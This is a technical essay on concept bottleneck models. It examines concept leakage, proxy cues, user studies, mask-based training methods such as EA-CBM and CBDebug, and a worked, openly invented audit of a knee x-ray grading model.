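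Hard concepts don't rule out leakage completely. Mahinpei and colleagues divided pictures of digits with random planes through the space of pixel values, and used the side each picture fell on as a meaningless yes-or-no concept. As they added more of these, the hard concepts became better at predicting whether a digit was odd or even, because enough yes-or-no answers can identify a picture, whatever the questions are. Soft versions of the concepts predicted this even better.

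Havasi and colleagues also measure how much reason a model has to leak. Their completeness score is

*I*(*Y*; *C*) / *I*(*Y*; *C*, *X*)

where *X* is the picture. It equals 1 when the picture contains no information about the label beyond the concepts, or *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) = 0. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) uses the failure of this condition to define leakage about the label, and accepts such leakage if it is well controlled, much as the case for benign leakage does. But the condition describes the data and the concept list, so it can't show whether a particular model leaks. The same work argues that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

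### Training on shuffled labels

Another test removes the concepts' meaning and checks whether the model still works. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, shuffled the concept labels across training images and retrained each model. The labels kept their frequencies and combinations but were no longer related to the images. A model that uses concepts only for their meaning should then do no better than chance.

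On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a hard CBM's accuracy fell to 1.0%, which is chance. In a label-free CBM, a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP scores how well each one matches a picture, so nobody has to label the concepts. This model reached 65.3%, about the same as the 64.8% it reached with the proper labels. Its label predictor uses continuous concept scores, which evidently can identify the class even when the concept names are arbitrary.

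A label-free CBM normally discards concepts that its scores fail to match well. Park switched this filter off because, with shuffled labels, it would have discarded every concept. The experiment shows that the model's accuracy needn't depend on the meaning of its concepts, but the usual filter would have caught this extreme case.

The hard CBM's result doesn't conflict with Mahinpei and colleagues' result on random concepts. Their concepts were meaningless but could still be computed from the image. A hard concept predictor has nothing to learn from shuffled labels because they can't be computed from the image.

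For the same reason, this test provides no evidence about the reporting claim. Shuffling separates the "red wing" label from reeds as well as from wings, so a hard model that had always used reeds would also fall to chance and pass the test.

### An explanation that follows the cue

Suppose a hard CBM's "bone spurs" value actually follows the narrowing of the joint, which isn't among the model's concepts. The label predictor is linear, with readable weights, and grades a knee as severe when the value is 1. In this invented example, 1,000 knees divide as follows.

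| | Narrowed joint | Normal joint |
|---|---|---|
| Bone spurs | 285 | 15 |
| No bone spurs | 15 | 685 |

Concept accuracy is 97%. The model outputs "severe arthritis, because of bone spurs" for the 300 knees with a narrowed joint. All 300 explanations correctly describe how the model computed the grade, since it did use the bone spur value shown. But 15 of these patients have no bone spurs, so the explanation is wrong about them. Another 15 patients have bone spurs that the model misses.

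The concept value is a copy of the cue, so all 30 errors are on knees where the cue and the concept differ, as with the reed predictor. If a clinic has many patients with a disease that narrows the joint without causing spurs, the explanation could be false for most of the knees that receive it, even though the model is unchanged.

Leakage measures do little to reveal a proxy. Suppose arthritis is severe in 90% of knees with both bone spurs and narrowing, 50% of those with one and 10% of those with neither. Narrowing then predicts severity exactly as well as bone spurs do, so the concept-to-label score is zero. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's conditional measure, computed with the true concepts, would be about 0.02 bits, which is easy to mistake for estimation error. If narrowing were on the concept list, its use as a proxy would count as leakage between concepts, because the model's "bone spurs"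 value would be far more informative about narrowing than real bone spurs are. This comparison is impossible for a cue that nobody has labelled.

The explanation misstates why the model chose the grade, even for the 285 patients who have both signs. They do have bone spurs, and the model did use a value with that name, but both the value and the grade would stay the same if the spurs vanished and the narrowing remained. The weights are misleading for the same reason, since the large weight on "bone spurs" is really a weight on narrowing.

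### The case for reading a concept from context

One could defend using narrowing to predict bone spurs on the grounds that a reliable indicator is evidence, and a 97% accurate one is good evidence. Experts often infer what they can't see. A birdwatcher who recognises a species from its head will usually be right about the colour of a belly hidden behind a branch. Some concepts, such as an animal's size, also have no particular location.

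Raman and colleagues answer several versions of this objection. They say that the local region of a global concept is the whole image, so every predictor of it respects locality. For concepts with a specific location, they accept that cues from elsewhere can make predictions accurate, but argue that relying on them removes the separation between concepts and labels. They argue that a model's explanation should reflect the presence of the concept, and that a prediction from correlated features is more easily disrupted by changes elsewhere in the image. They also distinguish locality from the usual worry about spurious correlations, which is that a model will fail on new data. Locality matters for whether the explanation is true, and their experiments found violations even in data that gave the model no shortcut to learn.

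The reply about global concepts is convincing, but the definition of a local region leaves a gap. Raman and colleagues require only that a local region predict the concept completely. With class-level labels, a bird's head might do that for "red wing", so the head would qualify as a local region for the wing. To exclude it, the definition has to refer to the features that make the concept true, which may differ from those that predict it.

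Their reply also doesn't settle what a model should do about a hidden part. Havasi and colleagues found that adding concepts on CUB kept improving predictions from the true concepts after the completeness score had reached 1. They explain that a concept label can contain information that the picture lacks, such as the colour of a belly that isn't visible. When the belly is hidden, a predictor that used only that part could only guess from how common each colour is. Inferring the colour from the species would be more accurate, and it is hard to see why that should be forbidden.

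"I can see bone spurs" and "this knee probably has bone spurs, given how narrow the joint is" may both be justified, but they support different conclusions because the first is an observation and the second is an inference. Suppose bone spurs and narrowing are each four times as common in severe arthritis as in mild arthritis, and are independent among knees of the same severity. Starting from even odds, a doctor who sees both should give severe arthritis a probability of 16/17, or 94%. If the model inferred the spurs from the narrowing, the doctor has only one observation, and the probability should be 4/5, or 80%. An explanation that lists both concepts without mentioning the inference could lead the doctor to count the same evidence twice.

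In the bird models, the inference can also be circular. If a model recognises a cardinal, infers a red wing from that and then explains "cardinal, because of a red wing", the explanation gives a user who doubts the identification no further reason to accept it, even if the wing is red.

Whether inference is good enough therefore depends on what the user needs:

- Someone searching an archive for species with red wings needs values that are usually right, and an inferred value serves as well as a seen one.
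- A doctor who wants to know which x-rays to examine for bone spurs can also use an inferred value, provided it remains reliable for the patients at hand.
- A surgeon deciding whether to remove a spur needs to know that this knee has one. An inference from narrowing is a reason to look for it, but not enough to operate.
- Someone checking whether the model's grade is justified needs to know what the model responded to. An inferred concept hides that, even when its value is correct.

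The objection also affects how we should read some earlier experiments. When Huang and colleagues removed a bird's head and the model still reported a grey forehead, it may have been inferring the hidden part from the visible ones, as a birdwatcher would. We can't determine from a masking test alone whether the model made a reasonable inference or doesn't use that part of the image even when it is visible. But the objection doesn't justify a change in a predictor's score for the back when the belly is covered and the back is still visible.

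Inference from context is even less of an excuse for the results on SUB, where the changed attribute was visible and ordinary CBMs still reported the old one more often than the new one. An expert who infers the colour of a bird's hidden crown will drop the inference on seeing that the crown is yellow. Reading a concept from context is legitimate for a hidden part, as long as the model relies on direct evidence when the part is visible and the user knows which of the two the model used. CBMs normally show the same kind of number whether the concept was read from the part itself or from context.

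### Whether users notice

User studies give some idea of how often people catch wrong concepts. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) analysed two experiments with 705 participants in total. In one, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they distinguished two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Some participants had no help, some saw only the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and some could change the concepts and see the answer update.

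| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no help | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy with the model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Accuracy with concepts shown | 83% | 82% |
| Accuracy with concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong concepts that users changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that users changed | 9% | 5% |

People changed wrong concepts much more often than right ones, so they were paying some attention to the picture or text, but they left at least two thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged. The sparrow test should have been easy, because Bogani and colleagues chose photographs that clearly showed all six features and checked the labels by hand.

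Someone who left a wrong concept unchanged may not have believed it. About a third of the people who could change concepts never changed any, and some of them may have noticed errors and chosen the other answer instead. If we exclude this third and assume they saw a typical share of the errors, the remaining people changed about half of the wrong sparrow concepts and a third of the wrong email concepts.

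Seeing concepts didn't make people follow the model blindly. For emails that the model got wrong, participants who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. Participants who could change concepts were more accurate on sparrows when they changed at least one (88%) than when they changed none (79%), but there was no such difference for emails. They chose when to intervene, so this doesn't show that intervening improved their accuracy. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups that had the model's help.

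A smaller study of specialists gives more reason for concern. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to each diagnose ten skin images with the help of a CBM. The model's concept accuracy was 91% on its test data, but it diagnosed only 70% of the study's images correctly. The experts agreed with the model 81.8% of the time when they didn't adjust any concepts, and with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time when they did. Furby and colleagues interpret this as over-trust among those who didn't intervene.

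That interpretation goes a little beyond the data, since experts probably adjusted concepts on the images where they already doubted the model. But across all the images, they agreed with its original answer 77.5% of the time, more often than it was right, so they must have shared at least a quarter of its errors. The study had no group of experts working without the model, so we can't tell how many of those errors they would have made anyway.

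The experts' adjustments also give reason to question the computation claim. Seven of the experts made 93 changes to concept values. About half of these changes switched a concept from present to absent or the reverse, but only 14 of the 93 altered the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model was not very sensitive to the concepts the experts considered worth changing.

Both studies concern concept values that are wrong or that users doubt. When a value is correct but comes from a proxy, the user sees nothing wrong. In the knee example, a careful doctor who checked the 285 x-rays with both signs would find bone spurs every time and trust the score, even though it isn't based on them.

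## Can data and training make concept accuracy better evidence of detection?

A remedy for proxy cues can strengthen the case for detection in two ways. Better data can make it harder for a model to reach high accuracy using proxy cues, so the same accuracy becomes stronger evidence of detection. Better training can make a model more likely to learn to detect the concept. But with better training alone, a model that relies on proxy cues could still score just as well on the same test, so accuracy would be no more informative. The case for detection would then rest on the training method and on other tests.

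### Pictures that separate a concept from its cues

In the earlier example, the presence of reeds matched the presence of red wings in 950 of 1,000 photographs, so a predictor that used only reeds reached 95% accuracy. Suppose a developer adds 450 photographs of red-winged birds without reeds and 450 of other birds among reeds. The reed predictor's accuracy falls to 50%, while the imperfect wing detector's stays at 94%. If the developer also trains on a collection balanced this way, the best weight on reeds falls from 2.94 to log(0.5/0.5) = 0.

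This works only for cues that the new pictures separate from the concept. CUB's 112 concepts form 6,216 pairs, and a predictor can also use the background or the species as a cue. Varied combinations of concepts still help, since Raman and colleagues found that they made concept scores more consistent.

Some combinations, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown, don't occur in nature, so developers have to generate images of them. But image generators have learned many of the same coincidences. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows typical failures. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a well-formed rose but left out the smiling face that the prompt asked for. The generator R2F roughly produced the unusual attributes but badly distorted objects such as bicycles. The paper's method did better on both counts.

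An unnoticed failure of this kind would harm training by introducing wrong labels. If the generator draws an ordinary blue jay and the developer trusts the prompt, a picture of a blue crown gets the label "yellow crown". People therefore need to check generated pictures, as Bader and colleagues did for SUB.

Labelling each image separately also makes accuracy more informative. A model that recognises the species and looks up that species' concepts can match all of CUB's class-level labels, but only about 82% of the image-level ones. Labelling errors reduce this advantage, because if workers were wrong about 10% of the time, even a perfect detector would score only about 90%. Having several people label each photograph would widen the gap between a lookup model's score and a detector's.

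### Labels from vision-language models

Hand labelling is expensive, so some developers get concept labels from vision-language models instead. Debole and colleagues compared such labels with human ones on CUB, CelebA (celebrity photographs) and Shapes3d (computer-generated scenes with one coloured object each). They tested CLIP, the object detector Grounding DINO and the chatbot LLaVA. The table gives average precision (the share of reported concepts that were right) and recall (the share of true concepts that the model reported).

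| Labeller | Shapes3d: precision, recall | CelebA: precision, recall | CUB: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

Grounding DINO was the best labeller on CUB and the worst on CelebA. All three labellers did badly on Shapes3d, although its concepts are simple colours, shapes and sizes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the dataset's synthetic pictures differ too much from the models' training data. They did not test larger models, which may label better.

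LLaVA had good precision on CUB, but its prompt named the bird's species before asking about each concept. A model that knows about birds could answer from the name without using the picture. The human labels seem to be the usual class-level ones, so such answers would count as correct.

On CelebA, where the task was to predict gender, the prompt gave the person's gender. Debole and colleagues trained a CBM on LLaVA's answers and measured its leakage. They ordered the concepts from least to most correlated with the label, then trained one classifier on the first ℓ true concepts and another on the first ℓ predicted ones. Their leakage score compares the two classifiers' F1 scores:

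LEAK = Σ_ℓ max(F1_predicted(ℓ) − F1_true(ℓ), 0) / Σ_ℓ (1 − F1_true(ℓ))

The CBM scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.41 for a CBM trained on human labels. Even its scores for concepts with little relation to gender revealed gender almost completely. Naming the gender in the prompt may have contributed to this, but the researchers didn't repeat the experiment with a prompt that left it out.

Both models predicted gender equally well, with an F1 score of 0.95, so good answers were again no guarantee of good concepts. On Shapes3d, a label-free CBM reached 0.96 on the answer, close to the 0.99 of a CBM with human labels, but their concept AUCs were 0.31 and 0.99. (An AUC that far below 0.5 would normally mean that the model ranks pictures backwards, so these figures are safer as comparisons than as absolute values.)

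The concept list can also be faulty when a language model writes it. Debole and colleagues found "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" in published concept lists for bird photographs. A model can match machine-made labels for a bird's voice without detecting the voice, since a photograph has no sound.

When concept labels are machine-made, concept accuracy measures how often the predictor agrees with the labeller. If the predictor matches the labeller on 95% of cases and the labeller matches people on 80%, the predictor matches people on 75% to 85%.

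High accuracy on machine-made labels can even be evidence against detection. Suppose the labeller marks a picture "red wing" exactly when it contains reeds. In the original 1,000 photographs, the reed predictor would score 100% and a perfect wing detector 95%, so a model that scored 99% could not be a perfect wing detector. Developers who train on machine-made labels therefore need a test set labelled by humans, including pictures in which a likely cue appears without the concept or the concept appears without the cue.

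### Training on the location of the evidence

Ross and colleagues penalised a model for responding to pixels that a person had marked as irrelevant. Yan and colleagues asked people to mark where each concept appears, and trained their Evidence-Aligned Concept Bottleneck Model (EA-CBM) to predict each concept from those regions.

EA-CBM uses CLIP's image encoder to turn a photograph into a 16 × 16 grid, with a vector *F*(*p*) of 1,024 numbers at each location *p*. Each concept *c* has a learned filter *w*_c and a constant *b*_c, which together give the evidence for the concept at each location:

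*e*_c(*p*) = *w*_c · *F*(*p*) + *b*_c

The concept score is the average of *e*_c(*p*) over all 256 locations, so the evidence map shows exactly how much each location adds to the score, without a separate saliency method. A linear label predictor then uses the concept scores.

To the usual concept and class losses, Yan and colleagues add three training objectives that use the marked regions, or masks. The first, region–filter matching, averages the vectors inside the region marked for concept *c* to get *r*_c, and compares the result with every concept's filter:

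L_match = −log [exp(cos(*r*_c, *w*_c)/τ) / Σ_d exp(cos(*r*_c, *w*_d)/τ)]

The loss is small when the features of a leg match the "leg" filter much better than they match the filters for "head" or "tail". The number τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

Matching doesn't stop the "leg" filter from also responding elsewhere. Spatial grounding therefore rewards positive evidence inside the region and penalises it outside. With *a*(*p*) = *w*_c · *F*(*p*) and softplus(*u*) = log(1 + *e*ᵘ), which grows with *u*, the loss is

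L_grnd = ½ [mean inside of softplus(−*a*(*p*)/τ′) + mean outside of softplus(*a*(*p*)/τ′)]

Taking separate means gives the inside and outside equal weight, however small the region is.

The third objective, matched perturbation, obscures the marked region with a mixture of blurred image, average colours and noise, then does the same to other regions of similar size on the same object. If the concept score changes by Δ_T when the target is obscured and by Δ_C when a control region is, the loss is roughly

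L_pert = softplus(δ − (Δ_C − Δ_T)) + ½ softplus(δ + Δ_T) + ½ |Δ_C|

With δ = 0.25, as in the experiments, the first term is 0.18 if obscuring the leg lowers the "leg" score by 2 and obscuring the belly lowers it by 0.1. The term is 0.83 if each lowers the score by 1. The other terms reward a large drop for the leg and little change for the belly.

The masks are needed only in training. Yan and colleagues compared EA-CBM with twelve other CBMs on six datasets, including FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds assembled from interchangeable parts. They counted a location as correct if a box around the strongest evidence touched the right region. The table also includes results from training with concept labels and masks for only 5% of images and only class labels for the rest.

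| Dataset | Location: best rival | Location: EA-CBM | Location: EA-CBM, 5% | Concept precision: EA-CBM | Concept precision: EA-CBM, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS | 56.0% | 83.2% | 68.8% | 88.4 | 78.8 |
| Pascal-Part | 59.5% | 89.7% | 80.9% | 90.2 | 80.7 |
| MonuMAI | 64.5% | 91.0% | 67.9% | 80.8 | 47.2 |
| FunnyBirds | 88.2% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 99.3 | 97.4 |
| CUB | 56.2% | 98.4% | 85.5% | 32.1 | 23.0 |
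| CelebA | 91.3% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 73.2 | 63.4 |

With full annotation, EA-CBM's location scores were 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points above the best rival's. With 5% of the annotation, they were still 3.4 to 29.3 points above those of rivals that had their usual full supervision. But concept precision fell, most of all on MonuMAI, where 5% meant only 53 pictures. When Yan and colleagues kept all the concept labels and removed only masks, precision on MonuMAI fell much less, to 77.2. A few masks were therefore enough to locate the evidence fairly well, but predicting the concepts as accurately took more concept labels.

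### The right place on the map

A high location score doesn't show that the concept score depends on that part of the picture. CLIP's image encoder mixes information across all locations, so the vector at the tail can contain information about the head. Small receptive fields limit this mixing, but in the audit of CUB they also lowered concept accuracy.

Yan and colleagues separately tested whether the concept score depended on a part by replacing that part with the average colour of the rest of the picture. They counted how often this lowered the score more than removing similar areas elsewhere on the object did. If the score were equally sensitive to every area, this would happen about 50% of the time. The results for CUB, from one training run each, show how far the measures can diverge.

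| Region objectives used | Concept precision | Location | Score fell more for the right part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| Matching and grounding | 32.1 | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| Perturbation only | 32.9 | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| All three | 32.0 | 98.4% | 96.1% |

In the second model, matching and grounding moved nearly all the strongest evidence to the right place on the map but hardly changed which part the score depended on most. In the third, perturbation training changed which part mattered most to the score but hardly moved the evidence. Judged by location score alone, the second model would have seemed far better grounded than the third.

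All four models had nearly the same concept precision, so the region objectives changed the models without making accuracy more informative. If a developer reported only the first column, an auditor could not tell the models apart.

The full method also worked less well on some data. On PACO-LVIS, removing the right part lowered the score more than removing another part of the object in 78% of cases, up from 57% without the region objectives.

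### Maps without masks

Few datasets have masks, so other researchers have tried to improve how well models locate concepts without them. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses neither masks nor human concept labels. A language model generates concepts such as "black beak", and CLIP scores how well each patch of the picture matches each concept. The network learns a typical feature vector, or prototype, for each concept. Training then shifts the evidence for the concept towards locations whose features resemble its prototype.

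CLIP scores each patch separately, so a head elsewhere in the picture can't affect its score for a patch of tail. But the finished model computes its concept scores from features of the whole picture. Jeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the method inherits CLIP's biases and that CLIP isn't designed to identify detailed concepts.

The new method located concepts more accurately than an ordinary label-free CBM on three of the four datasets. On CUB, its highlighted area included the right part for 72% of concepts, compared with 65% for the ordinary CBM. On photographs of cars, it did so for 72%, compared with 38%. It did slightly worse on skin images, at 85% compared with 87%.

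Its concept scores still depended only weakly on the marked parts. When Jeon and colleagues blacked out the marked part of a bird, the concept score kept 79% of its value on average, compared with 87% for the label-free CBM. They used no control regions, so some of this small drop may come from the disruption any black patch causes.

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses concept labels but no masks. The model produces a map for each concept as part of its calculation, and a training term favours sparse maps. But a sparse map can still concentrate the evidence in the wrong place, because the training objective doesn't specify the right one.

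Zhang and colleagues tested SL-CBM on RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs with 18 labelled attributes. Its concept accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 85.7% for the best rival, but it scored slightly lower on how well its maps overlapped the right regions (16.2% against 17.1%). It scored higher on the share of the highlighted area that fell inside the right region (44.6% against 39.3%). They multiplied both location scores by classification accuracy, so the scores reflect classification as well as location.

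In Yan and colleagues' comparison on CUB, two models with built-in maps had lower location scores than a standard sequential CBM, which scored 56.2%. SL-CBM scored 24.3%, and EA-CBM without its region objectives scored 17.8%. A built-in map makes a model's evidence easier to inspect, but doesn't ensure that the evidence comes from the right part of the image.

On CUB, correcting concept values improved SL-CBM's answers but worsened those of the two models it was compared with. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to SL-CBM locating concepts better, but its label predictor could also simply make better use of true concept values.

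### Repair after training

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) start with a trained model. A person marks the concepts that shouldn't affect its answer, such as "beach" in a bird classifier. Deleting these concepts is often not enough, because other concepts may carry the same information, so the researchers also retrain the model with a procedure called CBDebug.

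CBDebug first uses the model's own scores for the deleted concepts to estimate how strongly each training picture shows them. It then gives each picture a weight. To find the weights, it shuffles the class labels, which breaks their connection with the deleted concepts, and trains a classifier to tell real pairs of concept scores *v* and label *y* from shuffled ones. If η(*y*, *v*) is the estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled set, the picture's weight is

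*u* = η(*y*, *v*) / (1 − η(*y*, *v*))

Suppose half the pictures show waterbirds and half show land birds, and 95% of each have the expected background. Waterbirds over water make up 47.5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.475 = 0.53. Waterbirds over land make up 2.5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so each gets a weight of 10. After weighting, background and bird are unrelated. Finally, CBDebug mixes images of deleted concepts into some low-weight pictures, for example by adding bamboo to a waterbird over water, without changing the pictures' labels.

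Enouen and Galhotra had six people mark concepts in two kinds of model. PIP-Net uses typical image patches as its concepts, and Post-hoc CBM uses CLIP's scores for written concepts. The table shows accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.

| | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Concepts deleted | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
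| Deleted, then CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Ordinary retraining of Post-hoc CBM replaced the deleted background concepts with new ones, including "water" and "bamboo". After CBDebug, the most important concepts all described birds. The gains varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points for Post-hoc CBM, and weighting alone did slightly better than CBDebug on that model, at 55.6%. When a language model marked the concepts on CelebA, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

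These figures measure how well label predictions hold up when the background changes, not whether a "hooked seabird beak" score comes from the beak. Post-hoc CBM retrained only the label predictor, so every remaining concept score came from the same evidence as before. Any effect of the sea on the beak score would therefore remain.

The person can also delete a proxy only if it is on the concept list. When a "red wing" score comes from reeds, there is no "reeds" concept to delete. In principle, a developer who suspected reeds could adapt the weighting by estimating where reeds appear and using the "red wing" label in place of the class, to give more weight in training to red wings without reeds. Enouen and Galhotra did not try this.

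### A test that training has not used

A method that trains on location should do well on a location test, and perturbation training should improve results when parts disappear. Yan and colleagues used a different kind of fill for testing than for training, but the model still had to respond when a marked part vanished. Swapping an attribute, as SUB does, would be a more independent test, but none of the papers on EA-CBM, the locality-aware model, SL-CBM and CBDebug reports such a test.

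A model could pass the location and removal tests but fail the swap test. Suppose a "blue crown" score is high whenever the bird looks like a blue jay and its crown is visible. The strongest evidence for the score could lie on the crown, and covering the crown would lower the score. But the model would still report a blue crown if the crown were yellow. Alshami and colleagues suspect that ordinary CBMs fail on SUB because they memorise each class's concepts. Masks don't prevent this if every blue jay in the training data has a blue crown. FunnyBirds would be convenient for testing EA-CBM because its birds are made of interchangeable parts.

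Masks also can't help with concepts that have no specific location. In Yan and colleagues' version of CUB, 34 of the 312 attributes describe the whole bird, such as its size or shape, and "young" has no region in CelebA. EA-CBM learned these from ordinary concept labels alone. In text, a concept such as "time pressure" may be conveyed by one phrase in an email or by the tone of the whole message.

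In such cases, a person can still change the concept, for example by removing the deadline from an email while keeping the sender, subject and request the same. They can then check whether the "time pressure" score falls. Developers can train on some pairs of original and rewritten emails and keep others for testing, preferably with different senders and subjects so that the model can't pass by memorizing the training pairs.

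## What may an auditor or overseer conclude from a concept model?

An auditor usually receives a finished model, with no say in its training, and has to decide which claims about its concepts the evidence supports. The table lists five claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Test that supports it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The scores match the labels on data like the test set. | Accuracy on held-out cases that people labelled one by one, with the base rate and AUC or F1 | Whether the scores come from the concept or from a proxy cue |
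| They still match when the usual cues are absent. | Accuracy on cases where concept and cue disagree | Cues that nobody thought of |
| They respond to the concept's own evidence. | Changing the concept alone, then changing only its surroundings | Whether the edits look natural to the model, and how it treats concepts that nobody can edit |
| The label depends on them as stated. | Recomputing the label from the displayed values, and measuring leakage | Whether the displayed values are true of the input |
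| Corrections help. | Having real users correct a few concepts, then counting labels that become right and labels that become wrong | Other users, and cases unlike those in the test |

Evidence for a claim lower in the table doesn't establish the claims above it. In the earlier knee example, the grade followed exactly from a "bone spurs" value that tracked joint narrowing instead of bone spurs. An audit therefore needs a separate result for each claim, much as Alshami and colleagues present their benchmark as a profile of a model rather than a single score.

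### An audit of a knee model

Suppose a hospital is considering a hard CBM that grades arthritis from knee x-rays. The vendor reports 97% accuracy for the concept "bone spurs". (All the results in this audit are invented.)

The auditor first asks who labelled the x-rays, because many patients in the knee dataset that Koh and colleagues used received a zero for bone spurs without being assessed for them. Two radiologists then relabel the audit's x-rays without seeing the model's output, and a third settles their disagreements.

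Next, the auditor lists the features that usually accompany bone spurs. Joint narrowing is the obvious medical one, but the equipment can also matter. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip fracture model that relied on scanner type. The audit should therefore report accuracy for each combination of spurs and narrowing, and separately for each hospital and scanner.

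A random sample contains too few of the informative patients. In the earlier example, only 15 knees in 1,000 had spurs without narrowing. If the model found the spurs in 12 of those 15, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 52% to 96%. To find 100 such knees by random sampling, the radiologists would have to label about 6,700. Searching old radiology reports is quicker, although the reports may mention only the more obvious spurs.

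The number of cases needed depends on the bound the hospital wants. If a model makes no errors on *n* independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The next table gives the number of cases that would establish a bound with 95% confidence, including when the model makes a few errors.

| Errors found | To show an error rate below 10% | To show an error rate below 5% |
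|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 cases | 59 cases |
| 2 | 61 cases | 124 cases |
| 5 | 103 cases | 208 cases |

These figures are for a single group. An auditor who calculates a 95% bound for each of 20 groups should expect about one of the bounds to be wrong. To keep the total risk at 5%, the auditor can allow each group a risk of only 0.25%, which raises the number of error-free cases needed per group from 59 to 117. Two knees from the same patient also aren't independent, so it is safer to count patients than x-rays.

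The auditor settles for 100 patients in each of the two rare groups and several hundred in each of the common ones. This is how often the model reports bone spurs:

| | Narrowed joint | Normal joint |
|---|---|---|
| Bone spurs | 98% | 62% |
| No bone spurs | 30% | 2% |

In the vendor's mix of patients, spurs and narrowing agree in 97% of knees. The model is right on 98% of those knees and 66% of the others, so its overall accuracy is 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.66 = 97%, the figure the vendor advertises. In a clinic where spurs and narrowing disagree in 30% of knees, accuracy would be 88%. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups lets each hospital calculate the overall accuracy for its own patients.

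The table also shows that spurs raise the rate of "bone spurs" reports by 60 to 68 percentage points, and narrowing raises it by 28 to 36. With 100 patients in each rare group, the 62% and the 30% are each uncertain by about 10 points either way, and halving that uncertainty would take four times as many patients.

### Constructed cases

The people in the four groups may differ in more than spurs and narrowing. To hold everything else fixed, the auditor needs pairs of x-rays of the same knee. A radiologist and an image editor make two copies of 60 x-rays of narrowed joints on which the model reported spurs. They remove the spurs from one copy, and in the other they retouch an equally large area of bone but leave the spurs alone. A second radiologist, who doesn't know which copy is which, checks that the spurs are gone from one and still visible in the other.

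The model predicts spurs on 57 of the 60 retouched copies and on 30 of the 60 copies without spurs. Its score responds to spurs, since removing them reduced these predictions much more than retouching did. But the 50% rate on copies without spurs is still higher than the 30% rate on real knees that had narrowing and no spurs. Either the editing left traces of the spurs, or the model also uses another feature that occurs with them, such as hardened bone.

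For a cue that is easy to add, Adebayo and colleagues define a simpler test, the spurious score. They take pictures without the cue that the model doesn't assign to the cue's class, add the cue, and count how many change to that class. For a concept, the score becomes

P(model reports "bone spurs" with the tag added | it reported none without the tag)

The auditor pastes a hospital's tag onto 300 x-rays in which the model detected no spurs, and the model's output changes for 6 of them. That is 2% (confidence interval 0.7% to 4.3%), so the tag has little effect on this model.

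Because the model is hard, the auditor can easily check how the grade depends on the concepts. The auditor enters only the displayed values into the label predictor and reproduces the model's grade for every x-ray. Finally, radiologists correct the 68 wrong "bone spurs" values in the two rare groups, which makes 20 wrong grades right and nine right grades wrong. If corrections were equally likely to help and to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence that they help is weak. Reporting only the net gain of 11 grades would have hidden the nine that got worse, and Verghese and colleagues' results on partial corrections give a reason to expect some grades to get worse.

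The auditor can now write that the "bone spurs" value agrees with radiologists on 97% of knees like those in the vendor's data, and on about two thirds of knees that have either spurs or narrowing but not both. The auditor can also write that the grade follows from the displayed values. The hospital could use the model to choose which x-rays a radiologist reads first. It should not treat "bone spurs: present" as a finding about an individual knee, because the model often reports spurs that aren't there when the joint is narrowed.

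### When nobody knows the cue

This auditor thought of narrowing and the tag in advance. Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when the person checking a model has not thought of the cue in advance. They trained networks on hand x-rays, knee x-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they gave one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as reliant on a cue if its spurious score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

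They then applied three kinds of post hoc explanation, which explain an ordinary network after training. These were heat maps, TCAV (which measures how much an answer depends on a user-defined concept), and a ranking of the training pictures that most influenced an answer.

When the researchers knew about the tag and included it in the picture, heat maps highlighted it. But the maps also highlighted tags that the model didn't use. For the dog photographs, when the model relied on the tag, one method's maps had a similarity of 0.79 to an ideal map of the tag alone, compared with 0.77 when it didn't. None of the heat map methods worked reliably for the blurred background.

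When the cue was unknown, the explanations did little to reveal that a model relied on it. TCAV's scores for ordinary medical concepts did not differ significantly between normal models and models that relied on a cue. The evidence on heat maps is less clear. For three of the four methods, maps from reliant and normal models differed on pictures without the tag, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But two normal models might differ as much, and an auditor with one model has no normal version to compare it with.

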